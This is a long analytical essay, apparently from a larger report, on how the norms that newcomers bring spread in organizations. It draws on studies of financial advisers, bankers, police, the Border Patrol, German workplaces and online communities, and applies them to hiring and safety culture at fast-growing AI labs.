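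The 2015 version covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. Advisers were 38 percent more likely to commit fraud in the three years after a merger if an above-average share of their new colleagues had a record of it. Since 1.8 percent of advisers committed fraud in that period, this is an increase from roughly 18 to 25 advisers in every 1,000. Fraud here means customer complaints that were not later dismissed or withdrawn, so the figures exclude any fraud that customers didn't notice.

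Dimmock and Gerken (2018) put the increase at 37 percent in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, a summary of the published results. They estimated that each case of misconduct led to another 0.59 cases through colleagues, and wrote that people seem to learn bad behavior from colleagues more easily than good. The experiment on rule-breaking described earlier had a similar result.

The effect was about as strong for advisers at the buying firm as for those at the bought firm. Because buyers usually keep their own offices and bring the other firm's people into them, this suggests that established staff pick up conduct from newcomers, as well as newcomers from established staff. Advisers also seemed to be more affected when the group they joined was larger than their own, although the evidence for this was weaker. Newcomers could therefore have more influence on a team's veterans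 when they outnumber them.

Managers can counter the spread of misconduct. Tookes and Yimfor found that after mergers, misconduct became a stronger predictor of who left the firm, which they interpret as a sign of better discipline. Misconduct can both spread and lead to dismissals in the same merger, and the balance depends on whether managers see it and object. But most violations of informal norms leave no record comparable to a customer complaint. For example, an engineer who talks a colleague out of raising a concern may influence the team for years before a manager hears about it.

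### Bankers and coin tosses

The research on advisers concerns the small minority with a record of misconduct. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested the more general suspicion that finance makes ordinary employees less honest, using employees of a large international bank.

Each participant tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, with money at stake for each winning toss. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group should report wins about half the time. Before the task, some participants answered seven questions about their job, such as which bank they worked for. The others answered questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched.

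Bank employees who had answered the unrelated questions reported wins on 51.6 percent of tosses, close to the 50 percent expected from honest reporting. Those reminded of their job reported 58.2 percent, and the researchers estimated that about a quarter of them had cheated. Similar reminders did not make employees in other industries more dishonest. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the business culture of banking weakens honesty. In a University of Zurich summary (2014), they define that culture as the industry's unwritten and informal norms.

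Random assignment is the strength of this design. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal said the key question was whether the culture makes bankers dishonest or dishonest people choose banking. Dishonest people were equally likely to end up in either group, so career choice can't explain the difference between the groups.

But it is less clear what the questions about work brought to mind. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued that the data also fit another interpretation. A reminder of work might, for example, make people think about winning or about what others expect of bankers, which isn't the same as following a norm they learned from colleagues. Collins (2022) went further in a critical post, *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*.

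*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) reports a similar experiment at other banks, in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Bankers there did not become significantly more dishonest when reminded of their profession. The researchers concluded that the original result does not apply to bankers in general, and that banks' cultures may differ.

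Cohn and colleagues replied that selective participation could have produced the different result. Banks decide whether to let researchers test their employees, and after the publicity in 2014, those with something to hide had more reason to refuse. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the original study, which relied mainly on one bank that had agreed to take part. The two experiments are compatible if reminders of work increase cheating at some banks and not at others. In that case, we can infer little from the fact that someone has worked in banking unless we also know which bank employed them.

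### A quantitative trader who joins an AI lab

Suppose a lab hires a quantitative trader, someone who uses mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. The coin-toss experiments give no good reason to expect this person to be less honest than other recruits. They tested people who still worked at banks, mostly in other jobs, and the bankers who weren't reminded of their work were honest on average. If bankers become less honest only when reminded of their work, the effect might fade once the trader has a different job and different colleagues. It might also persist in a team of mostly former traders, who would remind one another of their old work every day. No one in the experiments had left banking, so the results don't show whether either would happen.

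The results for financial advisers don't transfer easily either. Most of the complaints were about things like making unsuitable recommendations to clients or trading excessively to earn commissions, and a trader who manages a firm's own money has no opportunity to do these things. A lab worried about misconduct would also learn far more from checking a trader's record than from knowing that the trader came from finance. Among advisers who had committed fraud in the three years before a merger, 15 percent committed it in the three years after, compared with 1.7 percent of other advisers.

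Traders may bring habits that matter more than how honest they are. They may be used to strict secrecy, to pay that depends on individual results, or to risk managers who can close a position over a trader's objections. A trader used to such risk managers might find it natural that a colleague can stop a launch, while one used to competing for bonuses might see that colleague as an obstacle. None of the studies above measured these norms, so they don't show which reaction is more common or whether either lasts after a trader changes employers.

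The insurance study suggests that a trader might carry over less than an engineer. Dokko and colleagues argue that people misapply old habits most when a new situation looks familiar but works differently. A trader at a first launch meeting knows that it is unfamiliar and has a reason to ask how it works. But a trader whose job at the lab is to build and test models may still apply old habits to that work.

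### Engineers from large technology companies

An engineer who moves from a large technology company to an AI lab is more easily misled. The tools, job titles and meetings may be much the same, so the engineer can easily assume that the rules about who may stop a launch are too. Because the labs hire many people from these companies, the engineer also has more colleagues who support this assumption.

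There is little direct evidence on this. The closest study, by Ahn and Greve, covers technology companies but concerns founders, who can shape a firm in ways that a new engineer can't. If the same conditions apply to employees, carry-over should be strongest among people who spent many years at a company with a coherent and unusual culture. A large company may not have such a culture, since its advertising and cloud-computing divisions, for instance, may run launches completely differently. In that case, an engineer's former team may be a better guide to the norms they carry over than their former company.

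Even for leaders, there is only weak evidence on whether they bring new norms to large technology companies. Zhu's *CEO turnover and cultural change* used Glassdoor reviews to compare three companies that changed chief executive between 2008 and 2018 (Google, Apple and Microsoft) with three that did not (Amazon, Netflix and Facebook). The results did not support the hypothesis that culture changed more at the first three. But the sample was very small, and the new chief executives had all worked at their companies for years, so they had few norms from elsewhere to bring in.

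A lab could get better evidence from its own staff. If the first-week survey suggested earlier also recorded each person's previous company and team, the lab could see how much newcomers differ when they arrive, and the follow-up a year later would show whether those differences shrink. People don't always act as their survey answers suggest, so the lab would also need to record who raised concerns about launches and what happened next. If former employees of one company still objected less often after a year than other newcomers with similar work and seniority, that would be much better evidence of carry-over than any study of bankers or insurance adjusters.

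## What happened when organizations and communities took in many newcomers at once

Researchers, auditors or reporters have recorded what happened when a few organizations and online communities took in enough newcomers to put their norms at risk. Most of these cases are hard to interpret because an organization in a hurry to hire often accepts weaker applicants and trains them less. Any trouble afterward may come from weaker hires or less training rather than from how many people arrived at once.

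### Police recruits in Washington, D.C.

In 1988, Congress made a large payment to Washington, D.C. conditional on the city expanding its police force to nearly 4,000 officers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *As Cities Move to Expand Police, Experts Raise Flags*, the city had to recruit 2,125 officers in two years, and the department put off background checks and accepted lower test scores. Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice* gives the number of recruits as 1,500 and adds that some went on patrol without any background check. Many turned out to have criminal pasts.

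Over the next three years, 200 of the city's officers were arrested, on charges from shoplifting to murder, and half of them came from the classes of 1989 and 1990. Whether that is disproportionate depends on the size of those classes. A 1994 Washington Post series, summarized by the journalists' association IRE, put them at a third of the officers on the street, which would make a recruit from those classes twice as likely to be arrested as any other officer. But if 2,125 recruits had joined and all had stayed, they would have made up 53 percent of a force of 4,000, and half of the arrests would have been slightly less than their share. The estimate of a third is probably better, because it counts officers on the street and some recruits must have dropped out.

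Even a doubled arrest rate doesn't show that the department's norms changed. Recruits are mostly younger than veterans, and young people are more likely to get into trouble in any job. The department had also hired people it would normally have rejected. Suppose 4 percent of ordinary officers are arrested within three years, compared with 20 percent of officers with criminal pasts. If a fifth of recruits have criminal pasts, about 7 percent of recruits will be arrested, even if nobody influences anybody else. The actual figure is close to that, at 7.5 percent, if the two classes made up a third of 4,000 officers.

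The same department had hired just as fast before. Jerry Wilson, its chief from 1969 to 1974, told the Monitor that the department hired 2,000 officers in his first year and a half without serious problems. If so, the number of recruits alone didn't cause the later trouble. But Wilson was judging his own record, and he acknowledged that crime and the drug trade were much worse by the time of the later hiring.

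The recruits of 1989 and 1990 also joined a department that had largely stopped holding its veterans to account. Managers had ended performance reviews in 1985, according to Human Rights Watch. Internal investigators found one deputy chief guilty of misconduct and recommended a demotion, but he appealed and won a promotion instead. For years, officers under investigation for serious abuses cited his case in their own defense. A city council inquiry later identified 65 cases of misconduct, roughly a third of which involved lieutenants or more senior officers, according to The Common Denominator (1998), a local newspaper. Some recruits may therefore have learned from veterans that misconduct carried little risk, and adopted the department's norms rather than replacing them.

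One group of arrests suggests that the newcomers had ties to one another. In December 1993, 12 officers faced drug distribution and conspiracy charges, and 10 of them had joined during the hiring drive. Many worked in the districts they came from, where they reportedly had long-standing links to criminals. The department had hired a group with the same outside loyalties and then posted them together.

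### The growth of the US Border Patrol

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed another hiring drive more closely. GAO's *Border Patrol* (2007) explains that in 2006 the president asked for 6,000 more Border Patrol agents by the end of 2008, a 48 percent increase. That implies about 12,500 agents at the start. By September 2011 there were about 21,400.

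GAO's *Border Security* (2012) has yearly figures for Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, which also employs the officers at ports of entry. In the table, the newcomer share is the number of officers and agents hired that year on the southwest border, where most recruits went, divided by the total number there. The other columns cover the whole agency.

| Fiscal year | Newcomer share on the southwest border | Allegations per 100 officers and agents | Corruption arrests or indictments per 10,000 employees |
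| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 15 percent | 12 | 3.2 |
| 2007 | 26 percent | 13 | 1.7 |
| 2008 | 24 percent | 12 | 4.0 |
| 2009 | 22 percent | 13 | 4.9 |
| 2010 | 5 percent | 14 | 3.1 |
| 2011 | 8 percent | 14 | 2.5 |

Neither measure of integrity closely followed the share of newcomers. Allegations were most frequent in 2010 and 2011, when few staff were new. Corruption cases peaked in 2009, near the end of the surge, but the rate was higher, at 6.4 per 10,000, in 2005, before the surge began.

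A real effect could easily fail to show up in these figures, however. If newcomers attracted twice as many allegations as veterans, a rise in the newcomer share from 15 to 26 percent would increase the overall rate only from 12 to about 13 per 100. Allegations also range from drug smuggling to losing a badge. And corruption can take years to discover. One officer in El Paso took part in a marijuana-smuggling conspiracy for four years before her arrest in 2007.

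SaskNow's *Corruption at US border agency led to lie detectors* presents the hiring spree as a warning, partly because arrests for misconduct rose with it, from 190 in 2005 to 336 in 2012, an increase of 77 percent. But the agency's workforce grew by 43 percent over the same period, so more than half of the increase would have occurred even if the arrest rate had stayed the same. Nearly all of these arrests were also for conduct outside work, such as drunk driving, which has little to do with the norms of the job.

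Screening was weak during the surge. In fiscal years 2008 and 2009, applicants passed about 1,300 polygraph tests, while the agency assigned over 10,000 recruits to the southwest border alone, so most of them probably started without taking one. Applicants failed 46 percent of the tests between January 2008 and August 2012. Polygraphs misjudge people, and the failures include some applicants who never showed up, so this rate doesn't mean that nearly half of the untested recruits were dishonest. GAO also found that the agency kept no record of which screening tool led it to reject each applicant, so it couldn't tell which tools worked.

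The surge also weakened checks on existing staff. Agency policy required a new background investigation of every officer and agent every five years. Officials told GAO that they did few of these between 2006 and 2010 because they were focused on hiring goals, and by 2010 the backlog had reached 15,197. Hiring can therefore loosen a norm even among veterans who never meet a newcomer, because the people who enforce the norm are busy recruiting.

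Training suffered from a shortage of experienced staff. GAO reported in 2007 that the Border Patrol wanted one supervisor for every five new agents, but that the southwest sectors had between 7 and 11 agents per supervisor in October 2006. The Border Patrol also planned to move experienced agents from the southwest border to the northern one. In some busy sectors, the experienced agents had served for only a year and a half or two years, so there were "rookies training rookies", GAO's Richard Stana said in Government Executive's *Border Patrol to expedite training for Spanish speakers* (2007). Newcomers made up only about a quarter of staff along the southwest border in 2007. They make up about half of a firm that doubles in a year, so such a firm could run out of experienced teachers sooner.

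### West German mothers and their East German colleagues

A study of German workplaces tests whether newcomers changed the conduct of people who were already there, which the police and border cases can't show. The newcomers in the study had been hired through the ordinary process.

East and West Germans grew up with opposite norms about how soon a mother should return to work after having a child. In East Germany, where the state promoted full-time work for mothers, people called women who stayed at home parasites. West Germans had an insult for mothers who worked, "raven mother". In 1989, about 89 percent of East German women had jobs, compared with 56 percent in the West. When the Berlin Wall fell that year, hundreds of thousands of East Germans moved west and found jobs among West Germans.

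Boelmann, Raute and Schönberg (2022), in *Wind of Change?*, used social security records to compare two kinds of West German workplace. In one kind, East Germans made up at least 10 percent of the staff in every year from 1992 to 1996, and 16.5 percent on average. In the other, they never reached half a percent. The researchers looked at West German women who had a first child in 1986–1988, before the migration, or in 1992–1996, after most of it. Their estimate rests on this comparison:

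effect = change where many East Germans arrived − change where almost none did

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of new mothers at both kinds of workplace used to be back at work after a year, and that the figure later rose to 38 percent where many East Germans arrived and 35 percent elsewhere. A change that affected all workplaces, such as a new law, would explain 5 points of the rise, and the remaining 3 points are the estimated effect of the new colleagues. The researchers also compared workplaces within the same industry and local labor market, and used the exact share of East Germans at each one. The next table gives their results for each 10-point increase in that share.

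| Time since the birth | Increase in mothers working part-time or full-time | Increase in mothers working full-time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | about 2 percentage points | 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points |
| Four years | 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points | none |

At an average workplace in the first group, the share of mothers in work would therefore be about 3 percentage points higher after one year and 2 or 3 points higher after four.

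Workplaces that hired many East Germans had also grown faster between 1989 and 1991, which might have made mothers' jobs more attractive or more secure. The researchers therefore also compared them with workplaces that had grown just as fast without hiring East Germans, and got similar results. Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that the norms newcomers bring can matter separately from the pace of hiring. The arrivals also did not affect the employment of men or older women, as one would expect if the effect came from a norm about mothers.

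East German women had more influence than East German men, and one year after the birth, colleagues in the same occupation had more influence than other colleagues. Mothers also became more likely to return to the same employer. Boelmann and colleagues think East German women passed on practical knowledge of how to combine a job with a small child, and that pressure from bosses was probably not the main cause.

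Among women who had a first child in 2003–2006, East Germans were 14.7 percentage points more likely than West Germans to have a regular job four years later, according to the 2024 version of Boelmann and colleagues' paper. If a tenth of a workplace's staff switches from the Western norm to the Eastern one, the staff's average propensity to work rises by about 1.5 points. West German mothers moved by 1.1 to 1.6 points, about as far as if they had adopted the new average. The comparison is rough, because the gap is from a decade later and many of the new colleagues were men or had no small children. But it casts doubt on the assumption in the small model of drift that veterans keep their views while newcomers adjust.

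Boelmann and colleagues found no significant effect on mothers' employment one year after the birth where East Germans made up less than 9 percent of staff. They conclude that only a large inflow, of at least 10 percent, changes behavior. But smaller inflows may have smaller effects that are hard to detect. If employment rises 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the East German share, a workplace with 7 percent East Germans would show a rise of only 1.4 points. The 10 percent figure isn't comparable with the 25 percent tipping share from the naming experiment, because here only a few more mothers went back to work and the rest didn't change what they did.

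One reason to treat this test with caution is that it appears in the 2022 draft but not in the abstract, introduction or conclusions of the 2024 version. The abstract of the published 2025 article also focuses on a different part of the research, which follows women who moved between the two halves of the country.

The two norms were not equally durable. East German women who moved west closed less than half of the gap with their new colleagues, and those who had been there longer were hardly any closer. West German women who moved east came to behave almost exactly like East Germans, and more so the longer they had been there. The vehicle inspectors described earlier, by contrast, made all of their adjustment within a month. A norm that people need time to understand may keep spreading long after an onboarding course is over.

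West German women who came home after at least a year and a half in the East were still about 5 percentage points more likely to be in regular work four years after giving birth than women who had never left. The researchers estimate that about a third of the women's adjustment in the East was lasting and the rest came from circumstances there, such as better access to childcare.

They suggest that West Germans had more to learn. A woman who had never seen a mother of small children work full-time could learn from colleagues that it was possible, while an East German who had grown up around working mothers had nothing comparable to learn in the West. The 2022 draft also points out that the Western norm costs a mother income and the Eastern one doesn't. At the software firm, learning favors the launch rule, because newcomers who have never seen a junior colleague stop a launch can learn from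 veterans who have. But the rule delays products, so incentives favor the newcomers' old habits.

### Online communities after a sudden influx

In the 1980s and early 1990s, users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, complained every September about new university students who didn't know the customs. After the internet provider America Online connected its customers to Usenet in 1994, newcomers arrived all year round, and users called this the "Eternal September". Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, studied a community that seemed to come through a similar influx unharmed.

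NoSleep is a forum on Reddit where people post horror stories. One of its strongest norms is that everyone must treat every story as true, so even commenting "nice story" is an offense. In May 2014, when NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers, Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically. The number of subscribers doubled in less than a month and kept growing at that pace.

Members gave three main reasons the norm survived. About a dozen volunteer moderators removed comments and banned people, and used a private forum to agree on how to apply the rules. Ordinary members voted down comments that broke the norm until Reddit hid them. Software flagged obvious violations, displayed reminders of the rules in the empty text box, and limited each writer to one story a day.

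The norm survived, but moderators tightened the requirement that stories be believable into an explicit ban on supernatural ones, such as those about demons or vampires. This annoyed established writers who thought they could handle such material well, and one told the researchers that he now contributed less. The written rule was easier for newcomers to follow but narrower than the norm as veterans had understood it.

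Kiene and colleagues interviewed only 12 people, including four moderators and only one former member, and acknowledge that they may have missed people whom the influx drove away. All 12 had joined by 2013, so none of them arrived in the influx. Doubling a forum's subscribers is also a much milder change than doubling a firm's staff, because many of the people Reddit subscribed automatically may never have opened the forum.

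In 2017, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues tested the effect of such growth more systematically. They analyzed over 45 million comments from ten Reddit communities, before and after Reddit started subscribing new users to each of them. Votes for comments dipped at first but soon recovered. Complaints about poor content did not increase, and the communities' language did not become more like that of Reddit as a whole. However, members did concentrate their attention on a smaller proportion of posts. These results support the view that a community can absorb a huge influx, although the measures would miss a change in norms that did not affect votes or vocabulary.

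Wikipedia also protected its standards during rapid growth, but with a worse result for its newcomers. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues argued in 2013 that experienced editors had responded to the many new contributors by rejecting more of their work, often using software. Many well-meaning newcomers then left, and the number of active editors declined. The formal rules also became harder to change, particularly for newer editors. Kiene and colleagues accept that methods that prevent a short-term disaster may be hard to undo and may be wrong for a community whose growth has slowed.

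A community can also change without conflict and without anyone persuading long-standing members to change. In 2013, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues traced the vocabulary of two beer-review websites over about a decade. New members picked up the site's current language, including its latest innovations, but later stopped adapting. The language kept changing, so long-standing members gradually came to sound out of date. On one site, reviewers who had learned to write "aroma" kept doing so while newer members wrote "smell".

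This is Ryder's distinction between people changing their minds and the group's membership changing. But word choice is an easy norm to change, because a veteran loses nothing if other people write "smell". A veteran who cares about the launch rule has a reason to object when newcomers ignore it.

### How the cases differ

| Case | Screening | Who enforced the norms | Written rules | How alike the newcomers were |
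| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington police | Much weaker than usual | Managers who had stopped reviewing performance | Yes | Some had ties to the same neighborhoods |
| Border Patrol | Mostly without polygraphs | Too few supervisors, and investigators busy with hiring | Yes | Unclear |
| West German workplaces | Ordinary hiring | Colleagues, informally | None on when to return | Grew up with the same norm |
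| NoSleep | None | Moderators, members and software | Yes | Many knew the looser habits of other forums |
| Wikipedia | None | Experienced editors and software | Yes, many | Varied |

The Reddit forum NoSleep and Wikipedia kept their norms even though they let almost anyone join. Open membership carried little risk because members could remove a bad comment or undo a bad edit in seconds. Police forces and firms have more reason to be careful about whom they hire, because a shooting can't be undone and a launch can't always be.

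The number of official enforcers doesn't explain the results. NoSleep had roughly one moderator for every 20,000 subscribers when the influx began, while even the most thinly supervised Border Patrol sectors had one supervisor for every 11 agents. But any NoSleep member could easily vote down a comment, anonymously and without risk, whereas a border agent who reports a partner still has to work with the other agents. An employee at the software firm who backs a junior colleague in front of a manager is in a position closer to the border agent's, so the firm can't expect ordinary employees to do as much enforcing as NoSleep members did.

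Written rules did not guarantee that newcomers would follow them. Washington's police recruits broke laws they all knew, in a department where senior officers had escaped punishment. The rules on NoSleep worked because people applied them consistently. Wikipedia's rules also worked, but they drove people away.

The German case has the clearest evidence of these cases that newcomers changed how existing workers behaved, although newcomers made up a smaller share of the workforce there than in most of the others. The norm was unwritten, and nobody had the job of enforcing it. Nearly all the newcomers brought the same alternative and could show that it worked, which newcomers who merely dislike a rule cannot do.

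## What this implies for fast-growing AI labs

About two thirds of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than a year, and at OpenAI the share is probably around half. How much these newcomers change the labs' norms depends partly on where they worked before. Public data on their previous employers is fairly good for OpenAI and patchy for the other labs.

### Who joins OpenAI

Google supplies about a quarter of OpenAI's hires, and Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half over three years, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, which summarizes a Business Insider article. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026) attributes these figures to Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes.

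In October 2025, The Information found about 630 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their current employer and had previously worked at Meta. That was about a fifth of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees.

The two analyses may classify the same person differently. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, came from the grocery-delivery company Instacart but had earlier spent a decade at Meta, rising to run Facebook. Simo belongs in a count of everyone who ever worked at Meta, but not in a count of people whose last employer was Meta. The broader count is probably better for studying how norms carry over, although it may include people who were only summer interns there.

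In February 2023, OpenAI employed around 59 former Google staff and 34 former Meta staff, according to Recruiting News Network. The company had 375 people at the time, so former Meta staff made up about 9 percent of it. Their share rose to 21 percent in under three years. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) puts the number of former Apple employees at more than 400, which is probably less than a tenth of OpenAI's staff.

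### Who joins Anthropic and the other labs

Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for Anthropic, but there is some data on moves between labs. In 2025, engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire reported in Fortune (2025). For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. A later analysis by Zeki Data, reported in Fortune (2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineering talent while Google DeepMind was losing it.

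Many of Anthropic's leaders also come from its rivals. All seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, and The Information's org chart of 64 people with power at Anthropic in May 2026 includes several other OpenAI alumni. According to Pasricha's *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, Google's research teams trained much of the leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere.

Across all roles, the labs' main sources of staff outside the AI industry are Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe, according to SignalFire (2025). Some of this hiring is concentrated in a single function. *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Anthropic repeatedly hiring data-center experts from Google, including Google's head of data-center design. A hundred people from Google would be 2 percent of Anthropic's staff but could be most of a data-center team.

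### Recruits from finance

In June 2025, about 150 quantitative researchers met Anthropic employees at a bar in Manhattan, where former hedge-fund staff encouraged them to apply. OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity were running similar campaigns, according to Bloomberg's report on the event (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Anthropic said it wanted these researchers for their analytical thinking and empirical methods. Quantitative traders are also good at making software respond quickly, which matters to a lab that serves millions of users.

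Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the share of its staff that came from finance. LinkedIn profiles suggest that over 150 people from hedge funds and trading firms joined the two labs within a year, according to eFinancialCareers' *Jeff Bezos' secretive new AI lab likes hiring from hedge funds* (2026). The labs had roughly 7,000 employees combined in early 2026, so these recruits made up around 2 percent of staff. That figure excludes earlier hires such as Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who has a background in quantitative finance.

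One person can also belong to several groups. Hedgeweek reports that OpenAI hired Tejas Sharma, an engineering lead at the hedge fund Citadel who had previously spent five years at Meta. To learn which norms Sharma brought, a lab would have to ask about both employers.

### Fewer questions for veterans

A firm that doubles in a year ends it with about 1.2 newcomers for each veteran. The veterans might manage to teach them all if they had time, but AI is making new demands on them. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Just reading everything their agents wrote would take non-technical employees half the working week.

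Newcomers may also be asking veterans fewer questions. In a separate study of its own staff, Anthropic quotes an employee who regretted that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". An AI model can explain a piece of code, but a colleague might also mention that the code once delayed a launch and that everyone was glad it did. The quote is one person's remark, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

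Anthropic has tried to keep engineers learning from one another through events such as hackathons and pair-programming lunches, according to Fortune (2026). These events could help newcomers pick up norms, but if two thirds of the staff are newcomers and people pair up at random, about 44 percent of pairs will have no veteran.

The labs' preference for experienced people might make this worse. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Someone hired for their judgment may see less need to ask how colleagues handle a launch. But good judgment might include noticing that a new employer does things differently.

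### Former colleagues and their managers

OpenAI's former Meta employees made up a fifth of the staff, less than the 25 percent that changed the group's convention in the naming experiments. They would have fallen short even if they had all shared one practice and refused to give it up, which is unlikely. But norms about launches mostly operate within teams. If OpenAI had assigned people to teams of ten at random, about 35 percent of teams would have had three or more former Meta employees, and 4 percent would have had five or more.

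The real distribution was probably less even. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, Calvin French-Owen described a "very significant" pipeline from Meta in engineering, particularly among people who worked on infrastructure. Some infrastructure teams may therefore have come mostly from Meta, while other teams may have had nobody from there.

Former Meta staff can also find one another easily because OpenAI's Slack has a channel for them. The channel may be purely social, but an engineer unsure how to handle a launch can still ask hundreds of people who remember how Meta did it.

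Newcomers from similar backgrounds have more influence on a firm's norms if managers share their background, because those managers can reward their habits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired senior people from large companies. MediaPost reports that OpenAI recruited executives from Google and Amazon for corporate and business development, and CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) lists similar hires at Anthropic.

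The small model of drift gives a sense of how much managers might matter. If everyone at a doubling firm closes 20 percent of the gap to a managers' standard of 0.9 each year, adherence settles at about 0.67. If half the managers instead come from elsewhere and hold people to the newcomers' starting level of 0.4, the average standard falls to 0.65 and adherence settles at about 0.53.

### What people seem to have carried over

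French-Owen wrote that core parts of OpenAI's infrastructure felt "reminiscent of Meta". For example, engineers had built their own version of TAO, the system Meta uses to store the connections between people and things on its platforms. French-Owen thought highly of most of the infrastructure engineers who had come from Meta.

This is a good example of technical carry-over, but weak evidence about norms. Like early Meta, OpenAI had a hugely popular app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move quickly, so its engineers might have chosen similar designs even if they had trained elsewhere. Start-up founders also seem to transfer clearly defined practices more readily than vague ones, and a database design is much easier to define than a shared sense of when a junior colleague may stop a launch.

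French-Owen's description of OpenAI's code may be more relevant to norms. According to Willison, the code mixed libraries written by people with ten years at Google and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs, and nobody enforced a single style across the company. People seem to have kept their old habits where there was no common standard. Teams also differed a lot in culture and pace, according to a summary of *Reflections on OpenAI*. If each team also decides how to treat objections, newcomers could keep their old habits about launches too.

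There is less evidence on whether former Meta staff changed how OpenAI makes money. The Information reported that OpenAI had turned to strategies Meta favored for increasing revenue and users. At her first all-hands meeting as CEO of applications, Simo acknowledged that many people there had worked at Meta and said OpenAI should do things differently, according to two employees who described the meeting to The Information. Not everybody present was reassured.

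The unease shows that some employees took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that it had happened. A company with a popular consumer app and large computing bills has good reasons to study Meta's business, regardless of whom it employs. Agustin Lebron, a former Jane Street trader, made a similar prediction about labs in general without mentioning Meta. Lebron told Bloomberg that many recruits who had joined to build powerful AI would end up working out how to sell things through ads.

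### Who leaves

SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had retained 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If these are the shares still employed two years after joining, Anthropic was losing about 11 percent of these hires a year and OpenAI about 18 percent. In a firm that doubles in size in a year, that difference would raise newcomers' share of the staff only from 55 to 59 percent.

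These figures cover recent hires, so they don't show whether a lab is losing the people who remember its early norms. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 makes that question more pressing. Palazzolo points out in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees stood to become millionaires.

Rivals cite the effects of growth when recruiting from AI labs. In May 2025, Iain Dunning, who oversees AI at Hudson River Trading, invited researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic to get in touch if they were "tired of overhiring, the orgchart chaos, the lowered talent bar". But Hudson River Trading may have had a similar problem. eFinancialCareers reports suggestions that the firm's culture changed after an influx of outside hires, and that AI firms now seem to find it easier to lure its staff away. That would fit the feedback loop in which newcomers change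 a firm and veterans leave, but eFinancialCareers doesn't say who made the suggestions or whether the people leaving were veterans.

### Written commitments and informal norms

Labs publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each requires. Some include thresholds that determine whether the lab may release a model. Other practices, such as raising a concern, delaying a launch or speaking frankly to an outside evaluator, depend on how colleagues behave.

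| Practice | What maintains it | How a large intake could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applying a release threshold | A published text and named officials | Testers from elsewhere may read borderline results more leniently |
| Raising a concern | Colleagues who thank the person | Newcomers don't know that they should, and stay silent |
| Delaying a launch | Managers who accept the lost time | Managers from elsewhere may see delay as failure |
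| Speaking frankly to outside evaluators | Confidence that nobody will punish it | Newcomers can't tell what is safe to say, and so say less |

The evidence suggests that newcomers threaten informal norms more than written rules. An explicit rule on the Reddit forum NoSleep survived a huge influx of new members, while the unwritten norm about mothers' jobs in German workplaces shifted. But written rules did little good in the Washington police once managers stopped enforcing them, so a lab's safety framework also needs people who insist that it be followed.

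Executives can change a lab's written commitments more easily than its norms, but outsiders can compare the old and new versions. Employees may be the only people who notice when nobody raises concerns anymore.

The two also depend on each other. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that can help an untrained person carry out a serious cyberattack. An engineer finds that the model succeeds in two of 50 attempts, and the team has to decide whether that counts. If the engineer keeps quiet because nobody else seems worried, the lab can follow its framework to the letter and still release the model.

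At Anthropic, hiring could affect even the formal safeguards if newcomers hold many of the employee votes. The company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), explains that its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and that the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Employees other than the founders get a special class of stock with votes on a few matters. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

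### What the labs do about it

Anthropic relies heavily on choosing people who already share its values. It now reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. A source told Axios that chief executive Dario Amodei has expressed concern about people joining for the money rather than the mission, and the question seems to reflect that concern.

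In the models, selective hiring is one of the few things that can preserve a norm indefinitely, so this is worth trying. But candidates can guess the right answer. Fore reports that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for coaching, and one wrote on an anonymous website that they were being honest when they admitted that the thought of worthless stock made them unhappy.

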